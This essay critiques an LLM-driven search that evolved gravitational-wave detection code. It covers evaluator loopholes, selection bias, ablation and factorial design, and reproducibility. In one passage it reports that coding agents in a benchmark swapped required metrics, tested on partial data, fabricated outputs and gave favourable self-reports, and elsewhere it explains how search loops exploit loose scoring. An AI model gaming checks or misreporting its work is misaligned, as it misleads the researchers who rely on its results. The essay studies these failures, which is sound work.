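Wang and Zeng include a limit of 0.2 seconds as a constraint in their mathematical statement of the problem, and they applied it when they later re-scored all 877 programs. They never say that it applied to the table with the headline score of 5,241. It seems not to have applied to the seed, at least, because the seed's distances in that table are so close to what chance would give at ±10 seconds. But Wang and Zeng describe programs with scores above 4,000 in the re-scoring, so some programs seem to score high even with the limit. Their project page explains how to run the search but doesn't give the evaluator's settings,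 so someone would have to check the evaluator's code and settings in the repository to find out whether the limit applied to the table.

The node-486 program returns a tolerance that measures how much the detection statistic varies near a trigger, in the statistic's own units, but the evaluator treats it as a time in seconds. To calculate this tolerance, which the code calls a "local timing uncertainty", the program takes the statistic at the trigger and at five steps on either side, computes a weighted standard deviation of these 11 values, and returns the result or 0.01, whichever is larger.

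For properly whitened noise, the statistic would be about 195 and its random scatter about 4%, or 8 units. The evaluator would use that as a tolerance of 8 seconds, and a random trigger would match an injection 59% of the time. The program's faulty whitening could make the true figure much larger or smaller, so this is only a rough guide. Whatever the true figure, the lack of proper units means that multiplying the statistic by ten would make every tolerance ten times as wide without changing the order of the triggers. Without a limit, a search loop could raise scores by making the statistic larger, without improving detection.

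But chance matches alone can't explain the headline score. At 4.3 false alarms a month, noise produces one trigger above the threshold in seven days, and one trigger can match only one injection. Even if every random trigger matched, the total score would be about 1,040. To reach 2,065 Mpc at this rate, a program has to find up to a tenth of the roughly 22,400 injections in the seven days, depending on their masses. It needs more than a thousand triggers in the injected data that rank above all but one of the noise triggers. Real detections would produce these triggers, but so would anything else that raises the ranking statistic in the injected data.

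### Other evaluators with loopholes

A search loop keeps whatever scores well, so if the score differs from the real goal, the loop can select a program that misses the goal without anyone intending it. Georgiev and colleagues found this with AlphaEvolve in 2025. Some of their verifiers checked a condition at a limited number of points when it was supposed to hold everywhere, and the search found solutions that passed the check but didn't satisfy the condition.

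The risk is greater when the system that writes a program also measures its performance. *gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026) tested 15 configurations of coding agents on eight tasks from gravitational-wave astronomy, such as approximating expensive simulations and choosing a compact set of templates. Two configurations failed basic integrity checks on their submissions. Some of the other 13 replaced the required metric with another, tested on only part of the data, broke the rules of the task or fabricated outputs. Many of these faults caused no error message, and the agents' own reports could still look favourable.

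Islam and colleagues therefore ignored the agents' own scores and used a separate program to compute a fixed metric for the submitted models on the complete validation data. Evo-MCTS mostly has this separation already, since the candidate programs don't contain the scoring code. The timing tolerance is the exception, because each candidate program can set part of the rule used to judge it.

### Seven days for the search and one for the check

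In the original challenge, the teams submitted finished programs, and the organisers scored them on a month of data that the teams had not seen. Wang and Zeng scored every candidate program in their search on the first seven days of the public dataset, divided into 39 continuous segments. The score of 5,241 comes from those same seven days, so it is a training score, but the table compares it with the scores of searches whose developers could not use the test data to select a program. Wang and Zeng do not say whether they re-scored the other searches on the same seven days.

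Wang and Zeng did set aside a test set, a single continuous segment of 1.18 days with 3,782 injections. This is a real but narrow check on new data. One false alarm in 1.18 days is a rate of 25 a month, so the segment is too short to measure performance at 4.3 or 10 a month, the two strictest rates for which they give distances. Its noise also comes from only one part of the month, so a program whose results vary from segment to segment could do well or badly on it by luck.

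Wang and Zeng ran all 877 programs through this test, but their text gives no test score for the node-486 program. They report a correlation of 0.84 between training and test scores across all the programs and conclude that the improvements carry over to new data. This is decent evidence for the collection as a whole, since most programs that did well or badly in training did the same on the test.

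The correlation is much weaker evidence about the best program. The 877 scores range from almost nothing to over 5,000, and a correlation over such a wide range mostly reflects the difference between programs that work and programs that don't. It could be 0.84 even if the top 20 were ordered at random.

An example with invented figures shows how imprecisely a training score predicts a test score, even when the correlation is 0.84. Suppose that training and test scores both average 1,500 with a standard deviation of 1,000. A program with a training score of 5,241 is 3.74 standard deviations above average, so its expected test score is 1,500 + 0.84 × 3,741, or about 4,640. The typical error of that prediction is 1,000 × √(1 − 0.84²), or about 540. Test scores of 5,200 and 4,100 would both be unsurprising, and the lower one is below the 4,359 of Sage, the best earlier method.

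The missing number should already exist, since the program was one of the 877. Wang and Zeng also repeated the re-scoring with six limits on the timing tolerance, from 0.02 to 1 second. The correlation rose from 0.64 at the tightest limit to 0.84 at 0.2 seconds, then stayed about the same. The node-486 program's scores at all six limits would be more informative than its score at one, because chance matches increase in proportion to the tolerance, while real detections stop increasing once the tolerance exceeds the program's timing error. This program mistakenly adds 62.5 milliseconds to every trigger time, so if it detects real signals, its score should drop sharply when the limit is tightened from 0.1 to 0.05 seconds.

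### What picking the best of 877 does to a score

Every measured score depends partly on luck. If 877 programs were equally good and their scores followed a bell curve, the best score would on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and none of that lead would reappear on new data. The lead would be 2.5 standard deviations for the best of 100 programs and 1.5 for the best of ten.

How much this matters depends on the standard deviation. Koloniari and colleagues work on AresGW, a neural network for the same task, and cite a variation of about 3% between one-month datasets at one false alarm a month. If the scores of equally good programs varied that much, picking the best of 877 would add nearly 10% to the score, about half of the lead over Sage. Scores from seven days of data probably vary more than scores from a month.

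This calculation overstates the effect for two reasons. The programs differ widely in quality, so the winner needed less luck to come first. They also share the same seven days of data and much of their code, so their luck is similar, and 877 programs may amount to only a few dozen independent attempts. The realistic correction could be a few percent or well over ten percent. The only way to find out is to score the winner once on data not used to choose it.

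*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a single evaluation can be. Its search evolves programs that train simulated robots and other agents, and the results depend on a random seed. On a task of picking up and placing an object, one evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 on three seeds. If only the second seed had been used, the program would have looked like a great success. Even the average, 965, looks like a 141-fold improvement over the starting program's 6.8, although the new program failed on two of the three seeds.

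Their system limits the problem by testing in stages. Every candidate program gets a short training run with one seed, the better ones get a longer run with two, and the five finalists get full training with three. Before reporting a winner, the system reloads the program and checks that it is running the evolved code and hasn't silently fallen back on the starting program. Some bias remains, because the score used to pick the winner from the five finalists is also the score reported. But the best of five equally good programs would score only about 1.2 standard deviations above average by chance, compared with 3.2 for the best of 877.

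The developers of Sage are more cautious with their own result. Their page *Benchmarks* gives the average of three independent runs on the challenge's test data, with bars for the lowest and highest. Koloniari and colleagues recall that the developers of AresGW were also cautious when it first overtook PyCBC, declining to state the gap as a percentage because the month of data was too short and the two results were too close.

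### Distances that stay the same at every false-alarm rate

A search that tolerates more false alarms can use a lower threshold and so detect fainter signals. In Koloniari and colleagues' results for the challenge month, AresGW found 2,892 injections at one false alarm a month, 3,879 at ten and 5,436 at a hundred. Each tenfold increase in false alarms raised the count by 34 to 40%.

Readers can make the same comparison for other programs using the table of distances in Wang and Zeng's supplement. The gain in sensitive volume is the cube of the ratio between two distances.

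| Program | Gain in volume from 4.3 to 10 false alarms a month | From 10 to 100 | From 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 3% | 31% | 26% |
| PyCBC | 7% | 22% | 21% |
| Coherent WaveBurst | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| Node-486 program | 2% | 34% | 4% |
| Program at node 333 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Node 333 is the milestone with 1,932.0 Mpc in every column. Node 151 also has the same value in every column, 1,107.2 Mpc, and node 69 has 769.8 Mpc in all three columns that contain a number. So three of the five milestones in the best run found nothing more when allowed over 200 false alarms a week instead of one. The Savitzky-Golay filter first appeared at node 333, where the score rose by 1,046 points. If that score is an artefact, the jump is not evidence about the filter's effect.

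The flat curve may have a harmless explanation. A program with a strict built-in threshold might report only one or two triggers in seven days of noise. The evaluator would then have no measurements at higher false-alarm rates and might extend the last value, which would make the curve flat. Such a program could be a good detector, but its score would include distances that were never measured. A ranking statistic that gives many triggers exactly the same value could also produce a flat curve.

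The node-486 program has a different pattern, nearly flat at both ends with a step in between. One possible cause is that whole segments of data cross the threshold together. The constant K differs between segments, and nearly all the triggers from a segment with a high K could rank above those from the rest of the data.

This would help the score only if the constants were higher in the injected data than in the noise-only data. The program recomputes them for each version of the data. Its whitening amplifies some frequencies, and the power that leaks from those frequencies depends on tiny details of the spectrum, so adding injections might change the constants considerably.

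As an extreme case, suppose that each segment's constant in the injected data were unrelated to its constant in the noise. The 39 segments would give 78 constants, and the four highest would all come from the injected data about 6% of the time. Those four segments would contain about a tenth of the injections. With a tolerance of several seconds, nearly all of these injections would have a trigger close enough to count as found, and the sensitive distance would be a little over 2,000 Mpc without any real detections. A search that kept the best of hundreds of programs would have many chances to pick one that scored well by this kind of luck.

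This is a conjecture based on the code and some arithmetic. It would explain why a detector that looks poor in the code has an excellent score in the table. The correlation between training and test scores is some evidence against it, because luck of this kind would not usually repeat on a new segment. Such luck therefore can't account for most of the differences among the 877 programs.

### More distance than matched filtering

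The comparison with matched filtering is suspicious for theoretical reasons too. A signal with frequency components h(f), in noise with power spectral density S(f), has an optimal signal-to-noise ratio ρ given by

ρ² = 4 ∫ |h(f)|² / S(f) df

This ratio is inversely proportional to distance. In steady, Gaussian noise, no method detects a signal of known shape better than matched filtering, because the filter's output contains all the information in the data about whether the signal is present. The challenge's simulated noise fits these conditions closely, and in that noise Schäfer and colleagues found that the best machine-learning entry reached 95% of the matched filter's distance at one false alarm a month.

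At 4.3 false alarms a month in real noise, the node-486 program reaches 2,065 Mpc and PyCBC reaches 1,573 Mpc. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the program would monitor about 2.3 times the volume that PyCBC does. This is equivalent to detecting signals at 76% of the signal-to-noise ratio PyCBC needs. The program would do this without templates, using a statistic that ignores most of the signal's strength.

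Real noise contains glitches and changes over time, so the theory doesn't rule this out. Koloniari and colleagues also point out that PyCBC ran in a standard configuration, not one tuned to the challenge's range of masses. A better configuration would make PyCBC a stronger baseline. But neural networks trained on this range of masses, in real noise, give an idea of how much there is to gain. At the same false-alarm rate, Virgo-AUTh, the predecessor of AresGW, is 2% ahead of PyCBC in distance and Sage is 6% ahead, while the node-486 program is 31% ahead.

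Part of the gap could come from the data. If the seven days were quieter than the rest of the month, any program would detect more distant signals in them. The noise also contains real gravitational waves, because the organisers removed only those listed in one early catalogue. Koloniari and colleagues count 11 further confident events in the challenge month, including one that AresGW ranks very highly. The evaluator treats a trigger from such an event as a false alarm, which raises the threshold for searches sensitive enough to detect it but not for a program that misses it. These effects would make the comparison unfair through no fault of the program. Selection from 877 candidates, wide tolerances and segment constants that differ between the two versions of the data are more troubling, because they could produce a high score with little or no ability to detect signals.

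### A test with the wrong answers

A simple experiment would separate real detections from most of these artefacts. An evaluator would give every trigger a fixed tolerance of 0.2 seconds and score the program as usual. The evaluator would then move every time in the list of injections by 13 seconds, about half the usual gap, so that the listed times fall between the signals, and score the same triggers again. A program that detects signals should lose almost its entire score. If the score barely changes, the program's matches came from triggers unrelated to the injections.

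Breaking the results down by loudness gives a second check. At least a third of the injections have a signal-to-noise ratio below 4, too faint for any search to find reliably at these false-alarm rates. A real detector should find most of the loudest injections and hardly any of the faint ones, while a program that relies on chance would find both about equally often. Counting the found injections in each segment would test the conjecture about segment constants. If it is correct, nearly all the found injections should come from a handful of segments.

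The node-486 program and PyCBC should both run on the same new month of noise, with the known real events removed, to deal with selection and differences in the data. Koloniari and colleagues generated 27 additional one-month datasets with the organisers' public script, so making a new one is routine. At the speed Wang and Zeng report, the node-486 program would process it in 45 to 90 minutes.

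## Separating the effect of each component from chance

Even a sound score measures only the program as a whole. The node-486 program has a whitening gain, a boost, a wavelet check and many other steps, and we can't tell from its score of 5,241 whether all of them contributed or only one did. Anyone who wants to simplify the program or reuse one of its ideas needs to know which steps raise the score and by how much. Wang and Zeng tried to find out by comparing programs that contain a technique with programs that don't. This kind of comparison can't measure what each technique does, although their results look like such measurements.

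### Programs with and without a technique

Wang and Zeng had DeepSeek-R1 list the techniques in each of the 877 programs from their five runs. They rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1 and, for each of 24 techniques, compared the scores of programs with and without it. If both groups were large and followed a bell curve, they compared the averages. Otherwise they used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks.

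The rank test has its own measure of effect size, the rank-biserial correlation. Every program that has the technique is paired with every program that lacks it. The correlation is the share of pairs in which the program with the technique scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value of 0.5 means the program with the technique scores higher in three pairs out of four. Wang and Zeng call an effect negligible below 0.1, small up to 0.3, medium up to 0.5 and large above that.

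When one group was more than three times as large as the other, or either had fewer than 30 members, the researchers drew a random subset of the larger group to match the size of the smaller one and repeated the test. They did this 1,000 times. They counted a technique as highly effective if the effect was large and more than 80% of these tests gave statistically significant results.

They name curvature analysis and wavelet validation as examples of highly effective techniques. In the main text they add Savitzky-Golay filtering and "adaptive gain regularization" to those with the most substantial improvements, and they report p-values below 0.001. Two of these four steps seem to do very little in the node-486 program, where the wavelet check passes every candidate and the Savitzky-Golay filter barely changes the gain. Other programs may have used better versions, but a step can also get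 a large effect size in this comparison without doing anything.

### How a useless step can look effective

In a search loop, new programs inherit most of their code from parent programs. When Wang and Zeng repeated one step of their search 100 times, all the new programs inherited the parent's regularization technique. The useless parts of a successful program therefore spread along with the useful ones.

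For example, suppose a language model edits program 14 to produce program 21, which performs better because it uses a better threshold. The same edit also adds a step that has no effect on the output.

| Programs | Parent | Better threshold | Useless step | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | The seed or one another | No | No | 900 to 1,100 |
| 21 | 14 | Yes | Yes | 2,000 |
| 22 to 25 | 21 | Yes | Yes | 1,950 to 2,200 |

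Five programs have the useless step and 20 don't, which makes 100 pairs. The program with the step scores higher in every pair, so the rank-biserial correlation is 1, the highest possible value. Because the groups are small and unequal, the resampling procedure applies. In each of 1,000 rounds, it draws five of the 20 programs without the step and compares them with the five that have it. The five it draws always score lower, so the exact two-sided p-value is always 2/252, or 0.008. Every round is therefore significant, and the useless step appears highly effective.

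Resampling guards against results that depend on which members of the larger group happen to be in the comparison, but it doesn't create new cases. Only one relevant edit occurred among the 25 programs, and it introduced the threshold and the useless step together. If the language model had added the same step to program 3 instead, and program 21 had come from another branch, the step would have looked harmful.

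The real search tree has the same structure. The Savitzky-Golay filter first appears at node 333, whose immediate predecessor already scored about 3,500. By then, the winning program's lineage included wavelets, Tikhonov regularization and the curvature boost, so descendants of node 333 could inherit these along with the filter. The programs without the filter include the early, weak ones from the same run and probably many from the two runs that never scored above about 1,100. Any technique that arrives late in a successful run will look good when programs that use it are compared with programs that don't.

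Wang and Zeng call the analysis "controlled" and say they used matched controls. A matched control for a program with the filter would be a program with the same history and other steps but no filter. However, the procedure in their supplement matches only the sizes of the groups.

They also pooled each program's training and test scores "to increase statistical power", so 877 programs can supply up to 1,754 scores. But a program's two scores are strongly correlated (0.84 across the collection), so all 1,754 carry only about as much information about an average as 950 independent scores, even before accounting for the family relationships between programs. Treating them as 1,754 independent scores makes the p-values too small.

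The tags themselves are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 named the techniques in free text, at a sampling temperature that lets its answers vary between runs, and Wang and Zeng don't explain how they merged these names into 24 categories. Some categories overlap, such as "curvature boosting" and "curvature analysis", or wavelet transforms and wavelet validation. Random tagging errors would tend to hide real differences. But if the tags partly reflect comments in the code, later programs with more elaborate comments would get more tags. Later programs also tend to score higher, so a technique could appear to improve scores when it doesn't.

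Techniques that recur in separate searches are better evidence, because programs from different searches share no ancestors beyond the seed. Li and colleagues examined the winning programs from 17 tasks in their October 2026 study of RLDiscover, the system that evolves training algorithms for simulated robots. They recorded what each function does when it runs and ignored the language model's descriptions. In 16 of the 17 tasks, the search had replaced the usual squared error with a "robust" loss, which limits the influence of very large errors. They conclude from this that robust losses are better on 16 of 17 tasks.

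A component's recurrence across programs doesn't show that it improves them. The same audit found that all 17 programs contain a branch of code for a different type of algorithm, which they inherited from a shared template and which never runs. If recurrence measured value, this dead code would be more valuable than the robust loss, which appears in 16 programs. The robust loss is a more plausible cause of the gains, since it was not in the seed and limits a known source of instability. But if the language model tends to add this loss anyway, the count would be much the same even if the loss made no difference. Testing its effect would require putting the squared error back into each of the 16 programs and training the agents again.

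### Removing one component

An ablation compares a program with a version of itself that differs in only one component, so shared ancestry no longer matters.

Some components, such as the wavelet check, can be deleted without breaking the program. Others need a replacement, and the choice of replacement determines what the experiment measures. Replacing the whitening gain in the node-486 program with a constant 1 tests the gain against ordinary whitening. Removing the whole whitening stage tests it against no whitening at all, which would make almost any method look good.

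After a component is removed, the remaining parameters may need retuning, because the search selected the program's thresholds and constants with that component in place. For example, smoothing lowers the peaks that noise produces, so a program without it might need a higher threshold. If the threshold stays the same, the score drops, and the drop looks like the effect of removing the smoothing, although a new threshold would have prevented it. Both versions should get the same number of tuning runs, on data that the final comparison doesn't use.

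The same problem arises during a search. A language model that changes a program's structure usually changes its constants too, so a better structure may score lower only because its constants are badly chosen. In *From Performance to Understanding*, van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025) recommend using the language model for structure and leaving numerical tuning to specialised optimisers. They cite LLaMEA-HPO, a search loop that works this way. MadEvolve, a system for cosmology code, also separates parameter tuning from code changes. Comparing two structures is much more informative if the parameters of both have been tuned.

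The last part of the experiment is to repeat the comparison on several fresh data sets and look at the differences between the two versions. Suppose the original program beats the version without some component by 40, −10, 65, 20, 55, −25, 30, 50, 15 and 60 points on ten data sets. The average difference is 30 and the standard deviation of the differences is 30.2. A 95% confidence interval is

30 ± 2.26 × 30.2 / √10

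or about 8 to 52 points. The component probably helps, but on a scale where good programs score above 4,000, it adds about 1% at most.

Pairing, which means testing both versions on the same data sets, makes the component's effect much easier to detect. Some stretches of noise are quieter than others, so the scores of both versions might vary by 300 points from one data set to the next. When the data sets are the same, this variation affects both versions and largely cancels in the difference between their scores. If the experimenter tested the two versions on different data sets, the variation would widen the interval to about 30 ± 280, and the component's effect could not be distinguished from chance.

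For detection, each data set should be a separate stretch of detector noise with its own injections, and every trigger should have the same fixed timing tolerance. If the wavelet check does nothing, all ten differences should be exactly zero before any retuning.

### When components depend on each other

Removing one component at a time can still mislead. Consider two invented cases with components A and B.

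| | Both are needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Score with A only | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Score with B only | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Score with both | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Loss from removing A alone | 600 | 0 |
| Loss from removing B alone | 600 | 0 |

If components A and B together contribute 600 points and both are needed, removing either one loses all 600, so the separate losses add up to 1,200. If either is enough, removing just one loses nothing. Each then looks useless, and a researcher who deleted both on that evidence would lose 600 points. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one component depends on whether another is present. In the first case, A adds 600 points only if B is present, and in the second, only if B is absent.

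RLDiscover's search first finds an improved version of each of five parts of the algorithm, then merges these into one program in order of their individual gains. It keeps a part if the score doesn't fall. The merge may therefore drop a part that helps only in combination with a later one, and it can keep a part that does nothing.

A full factorial design measures interactions by testing every combination of components, with each one either present or absent. Five components give 2⁵ = 32 versions of the program. Each component is present in 16 versions and absent from the other 16, and it appears equally often with and without every other component. The 877 programs lack this balance. The design is also efficient, since every run provides information about all five components.

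The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, turns the 32 results into one number per component. Imagine adding the components to the bare program one at a time, in some order, and crediting each with the change in score when it arrives. The Shapley value is a component's average credit over all possible orders. For component i among n components,

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

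The sum runs over every set S of the other components, and |S| is the number of components in S. The function v gives the score of the program that contains exactly a given set of components. For five components, the sum has 16 terms. Removing a component from the complete program measures only one of these terms, which has a weight of one fifth.

The Shapley values of all the components add up to the difference in score between the complete program and the bare one. A component that never changes the score gets zero, however many successful programs contain it. In the invented family tree above, the better threshold would get the whole difference and the useless step would get zero.

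A single number can't describe an interaction, though. In both cases with A and B, each component has a Shapley value of 300. A researcher who saw only these values couldn't tell whether deleting A would lower the score by 600 points or leave it unchanged. Studies that report Shapley values therefore also need to report the results of the individual combinations.

For the node-486 program, five reasonable components would be the whitening gain, the Savitzky-Golay filter, the boost, the wavelet check and the rule for picking peaks. At about 15 minutes per run, the cost is

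32 programs × 10 data sets × 15 minutes = 80 hours

on a single machine, or eight hours on ten. The 877 evaluations of the original search took about 220 hours at the same speed. Retuning adds to the bill. If every version gets 20 tuning runs, that is another 160 hours.

There are two ways to shorten the testing. The Savitzky-Golay filter affects the program only through the whitening gain, so including the filter makes no difference when the gain is removed. That leaves 24 distinct programs, which take 60 hours. Alternatively, a half-size design tests only the 16 versions with an odd number of components. It can still estimate the effect of each component and each pair, provided that no interaction among three or more components matters. Such reductions are essential for larger programs, because ten components would have 1,024 combinations and take 2,560 hours.

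When a laboratory estimates many effects, some will look real by chance. Five components have five separate effects and ten pairwise interactions. Even if none of these 15 were real, there would be a good chance that at least one 95% interval excluded zero. The laboratory should therefore decide in advance which effects it cares about and check any surprising results on new data.

### What ablation revealed about game-playing algorithms

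One of the most informative ablations of evolved code so far concerns algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the RLDiscover team, used AlphaEvolve to improve two families of algorithms that compute strategies for such games. They then removed parts of the evolved algorithms to see which mattered.

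The measure of performance was exploitability, which is how much a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply while the others keep their strategies, averaged over all players. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by switching. The games were small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, and the algorithms involve no randomness, so random seeds don't affect the results. It is uncertain whether the results hold for other games.

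The search scored candidate programs on four training games: three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel (a bidding game), and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice. Li and colleagues then tested the finished algorithms on 14 other games. Many were larger or smaller versions of the training games, but others included Battleship and Colonel Blotto, a game about distributing troops.

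The first family of algorithms is counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR. A CFR algorithm plays a game against itself over many iterations. At each decision point, it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than the strategy it was using. In the next iteration, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. It outputs an average of the strategies from all iterations.

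AlphaEvolve could rewrite three parts of this process: how regrets accumulate, how they determine the next strategy, and how strategies enter the average. The result, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games in a comparison with established methods. It also had many more moving parts than those methods. Li and colleagues tested five of them:

- The warm start leaves the first 500 of 1,000 iterations out of the average, because early strategies are poor.
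- Asymmetric discounting makes the algorithm forget negative regrets quickly. It multiplies them by between 0.50 and 0.33 at every iteration, while positive regrets soon keep almost all of their value.
- Optimistic prediction counts the latest regret a second time as a forecast, and raises the total to the power of 1.5 to favour the best actions.
- Volatility tracking adjusts the discounts according to how much the regrets have been changing.
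- The boost multiplies new positive regrets by 1.1.

For each game, they computed a log-improvement score,

s = log₁₀(exploitability of the full algorithm) − log₁₀(exploitability of the simplified one)

A positive score means the algorithm got better without the component, and a score of −1 means exploitability rose tenfold. The interquartile mean summarises the scores across several games. It discards the highest and lowest quarters and averages the rest, which keeps one unusual game from dominating the result. The last column below converts the test scores into changes in exploitability.

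| Change to VAD-CFR | Score on training games | Score on test games | Exploitability on test games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the warm start | −5.256 | −2.003 | About 100 times as high |
| Use the same discount for all regrets | −4.192 | −1.065 | About 12 times as high |
| Remove optimistic prediction | −7.029 | −0.905 | About 8 times as high |
| Remove the boost | −0.954 | −0.204 | 60% higher |
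| Remove volatility tracking | −0.842 | −0.029 | 7% higher |
| Keep only the first three components | −0.802 | +0.119 | 24% lower |

Removing volatility tracking, the component the algorithm is named after, raised exploitability about sevenfold on the training games but made little difference on the test games. A researcher who had only the training scores would have overestimated its importance.

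WOP-CFR, the simplified algorithm in the last row, does worse than VAD-CFR on the training games but better on the test games. Its code is only a few lines long. In the comparison with established methods, it had the lowest exploitability on 14 of the 18 games. So most of the complexity the search added was unnecessary for new games, and some of it was harmful.

It is less clear which parts were harmful. Li and colleagues describe the effects of both the boost and volatility tracking on the test games as marginal, but a 60% rise in exploitability without the boost isn't marginal. If the effects added up, removing both would give a score of about −0.23, yet WOP-CFR scores +0.119. The components may interact, or the improvement may come from removing other features that have no row of their own in the table, including a floor under negative regrets and a rule that weights strategies by the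 size of the latest regret. A factorial design would distinguish the two possibilities.

The training scores also come from only four games, so the interquartile mean discards two and averages the other two. The score of −7.029 corresponds to a ten-million-fold rise in exploitability, which is possible only if the full algorithm solves some of these games almost exactly. On a logarithmic scale, an increase from an extremely small error to a slightly less small one counts as a huge loss, even though no player would notice the difference.

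The second family, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), builds a collection of strategies for each player. In every round, a solver sets the mixture of the strategies collected so far, and the algorithm computes the best reply to that mixture and adds it to the collection. AlphaEvolve's version, SHOR-PSRO, uses one solver while building the collection and another for the final evaluation. Each solver combines a regret-based method with a preference for the single strategy that currently performs best. Schedules adjust several settings as the collection grows.

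Removing the regret-based method made exploitability on the test games nearly 19 times as high. Removing the preference for the best single strategy gave a test score of +0.020, and freezing the schedules gave +0.016. Using the training solver for the evaluation as well gave +0.021 on the test games and +0.224 on the training games, where exploitability was 40% lower. The search had therefore kept a component that hurt performance, by this measure, even on the games it used for selection.

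The evidence supports the conclusion that the blending and the schedules make too little difference to justify keeping them, but it doesn't establish that they are overfitted artifacts, as Li and colleagues call them. The components' scores of +0.020 and +0.016 are changes of 4 to 5% in exploitability, reported without uncertainty intervals, and a different choice of 14 games could easily reverse the sign. The simplified version, PM-PSRO, drops these and several other components and has about 13% lower exploitability than SHOR-PSRO on the test games.

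The researchers decided what to keep partly by looking at results on the test games, so those games are no longer a completely fresh test of the simplified algorithms. As a further check for PSRO, they generated 1,000 random games for each of several combinations of players and actions, and both SHOR-PSRO and PM-PSRO beat all the established methods in every combination. They acknowledge that both algorithms come from a single search, and that choosing what to simplify took human judgement.

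A reader can predict where the simplified algorithm will fail because each remaining component has a known role. WOP-CFR adds nothing to its average during the first 500 iterations, so someone who stopped it after 400 would have no average strategy. This delay suits runs of 1,000 iterations, the only length in the main comparison, and anyone running fewer iterations would have to change it.

### Comparing components across many problems

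A component's effect can depend on the problem as much as on the other components, as the effect of volatility tracking did. Van Stein and colleagues propose making this dependence part of the standard evaluation through explainable benchmarking. This method runs many configurations of an algorithm on many problems and estimates how much each component, each setting and their interactions contribute to performance, whereas an ordinary benchmark ranks complete algorithms.

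Their example is a tool called IOHxplainer. It collects results from many configurations, fits a statistical model that predicts performance from the configuration, and then examines which inputs the predictions depend on. This avoids running every combination, but the model's attributions are only as good as its predictions. If the configurations come from a search loop, they will have the same problem as the 877 detection programs, so the experimenter needs to choose them so that components vary independently.

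van Stein and colleagues would then group problems by measurable features and look for rules about which components suit which group. The rules would go back into the prompts of the next search. For gravitational-wave detection, the groups might be quiet noise, noise with many glitches, and signals from light or heavy black holes. A finding such as "the boost helps only in noise with many glitches" would be more useful to an observatory than an average effect, and easier to refute.

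The paper proposes this approach but contains no experiment on an evolved program. It also distinguishes explaining existing results from predicting performance on new algorithms and problems, which it describes as beyond current methods. It adds that ablation studies are often missing even from modern benchmarking of optimisation algorithms.

### Ablating the search is a different experiment

Wang and Zeng report ablation studies, including the comparison that showed the 59.1% advantage over MCTS-AHD, but they ablated the search method. They replaced Evo-MCTS with other search methods, removed the page of expert advice from the prompts, and tried other language models. The average score was 2,670 with o3-mini writing the code, 2,220 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,396 with o1 and 1,071 with GPT-4o.

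Such results can help a laboratory decide how to run its own search. They don't show which lines of the node-486 program matter, because nobody removed any of its lines. An excellent search method can still produce programs full of useless steps. The comparison with MCTS-AHD also doesn't isolate the effect of any one part of the search method, since Evo-MCTS adds reflections, a population of programs and new ways of combining them.

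Chance is also a bigger problem for this kind of ablation, because each data point is a whole search, which takes a lot of computation. The five Evo-MCTS runs peaked at 5,241 and roughly 3,500, 2,500, 1,100 and 900. Their average is about 2,650, close to the figure in the comparison, and without the best run it would be 2,000. The standard error of an average over five such runs is about 800 points. The advantage over MCTS-AHD is 993 points, which could easily be due to chance even before allowing for variation among the MCTS-AHD runs.

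In the RLDiscover study, Li and colleagues ran 144 searches to compare their full method with five reduced versions, running each version three times on each of eight combinations of task and algorithm. The full method had the highest average, by 0.026 to 0.043 on a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible performance. But the differences varied so much between combinations that none of the five comparisons was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.195 to 0.383. They therefore describe the pooled results as directional. They also point out that three of the reduced versions each changed three features of the search at once, so their gaps from the full method can't be attributed to a single feature.

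## Repeating the search, the program and the finding

An ablation is only useful if other people can run the same program and get the same score. For code from a search loop, "repeating the work" can mean running the same program again, running the same search again, or having other people check the finding on new data. One of these can succeed while another fails. A search may never produce the same program twice, even if the program it did produce runs identically on every computer. That program may also score highly only because the noise in one week of data happened to favor it.

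### A program that fails without an error

The node-486 program uses no random numbers, so it should be easy to repeat. But its wavelet check relies on two functions, `cwt` and `ricker`, that SciPy's developers removed in version 1.15.0, released in January 2025. When Wang and Zeng posted their paper seven months later, the latest SciPy already lacked both functions.

A missing function normally stops a program with an error message. Here the call sits inside these lines:

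```
try:
    cwt_coeff = signal.cwt(local_segment, signal.ricker, widths)
except Exception:
    continue
```

`except Exception` catches almost any error, and `continue` moves on to the next candidate. On a current version of SciPy, the program would whiten the data, compute its statistic and find candidate peaks as usual. At the first peak to reach the wavelet check, the call to `cwt` would raise an error because Python could not find the function. The program would discard the error and the peak, do the same for each later peak that reached the check, and return three empty lists, exactly as if the data contained no signals.

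The wavelet check seems to pass every candidate when it works, but it can still wipe out the whole result when it breaks. Importing `cwt` by name at the top of the file, as the program does with its Savitzky-Golay filter, would have prevented this, because Python would have stopped immediately with an error.

Someone who knew the program well would notice the fault, because the program's lenient threshold should produce thousands of triggers in two hours of pure noise. The search loop would also have caught the fault, since it sends programs that find nothing back for repair. But an astronomer who had copied the code from the paper, and who expects few mergers in a week, could easily accept the empty list as correct.

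Search loops probably encourage this kind of code. Evo-MCTS drops programs that crash repeatedly but keeps those that skip over their errors and return whatever triggers remain.

### Keeping the program repeatable

Wang and Zeng knew about the dependency. The installation instructions on their project page fix SciPy at version 1.12.0, with a comment that this version is "specifically required". This protects people who follow the instructions, but the listing in the paper has no version numbers. The instructions also leave Python and nine other packages unpinned, so two people who follow them a year apart may install different versions.

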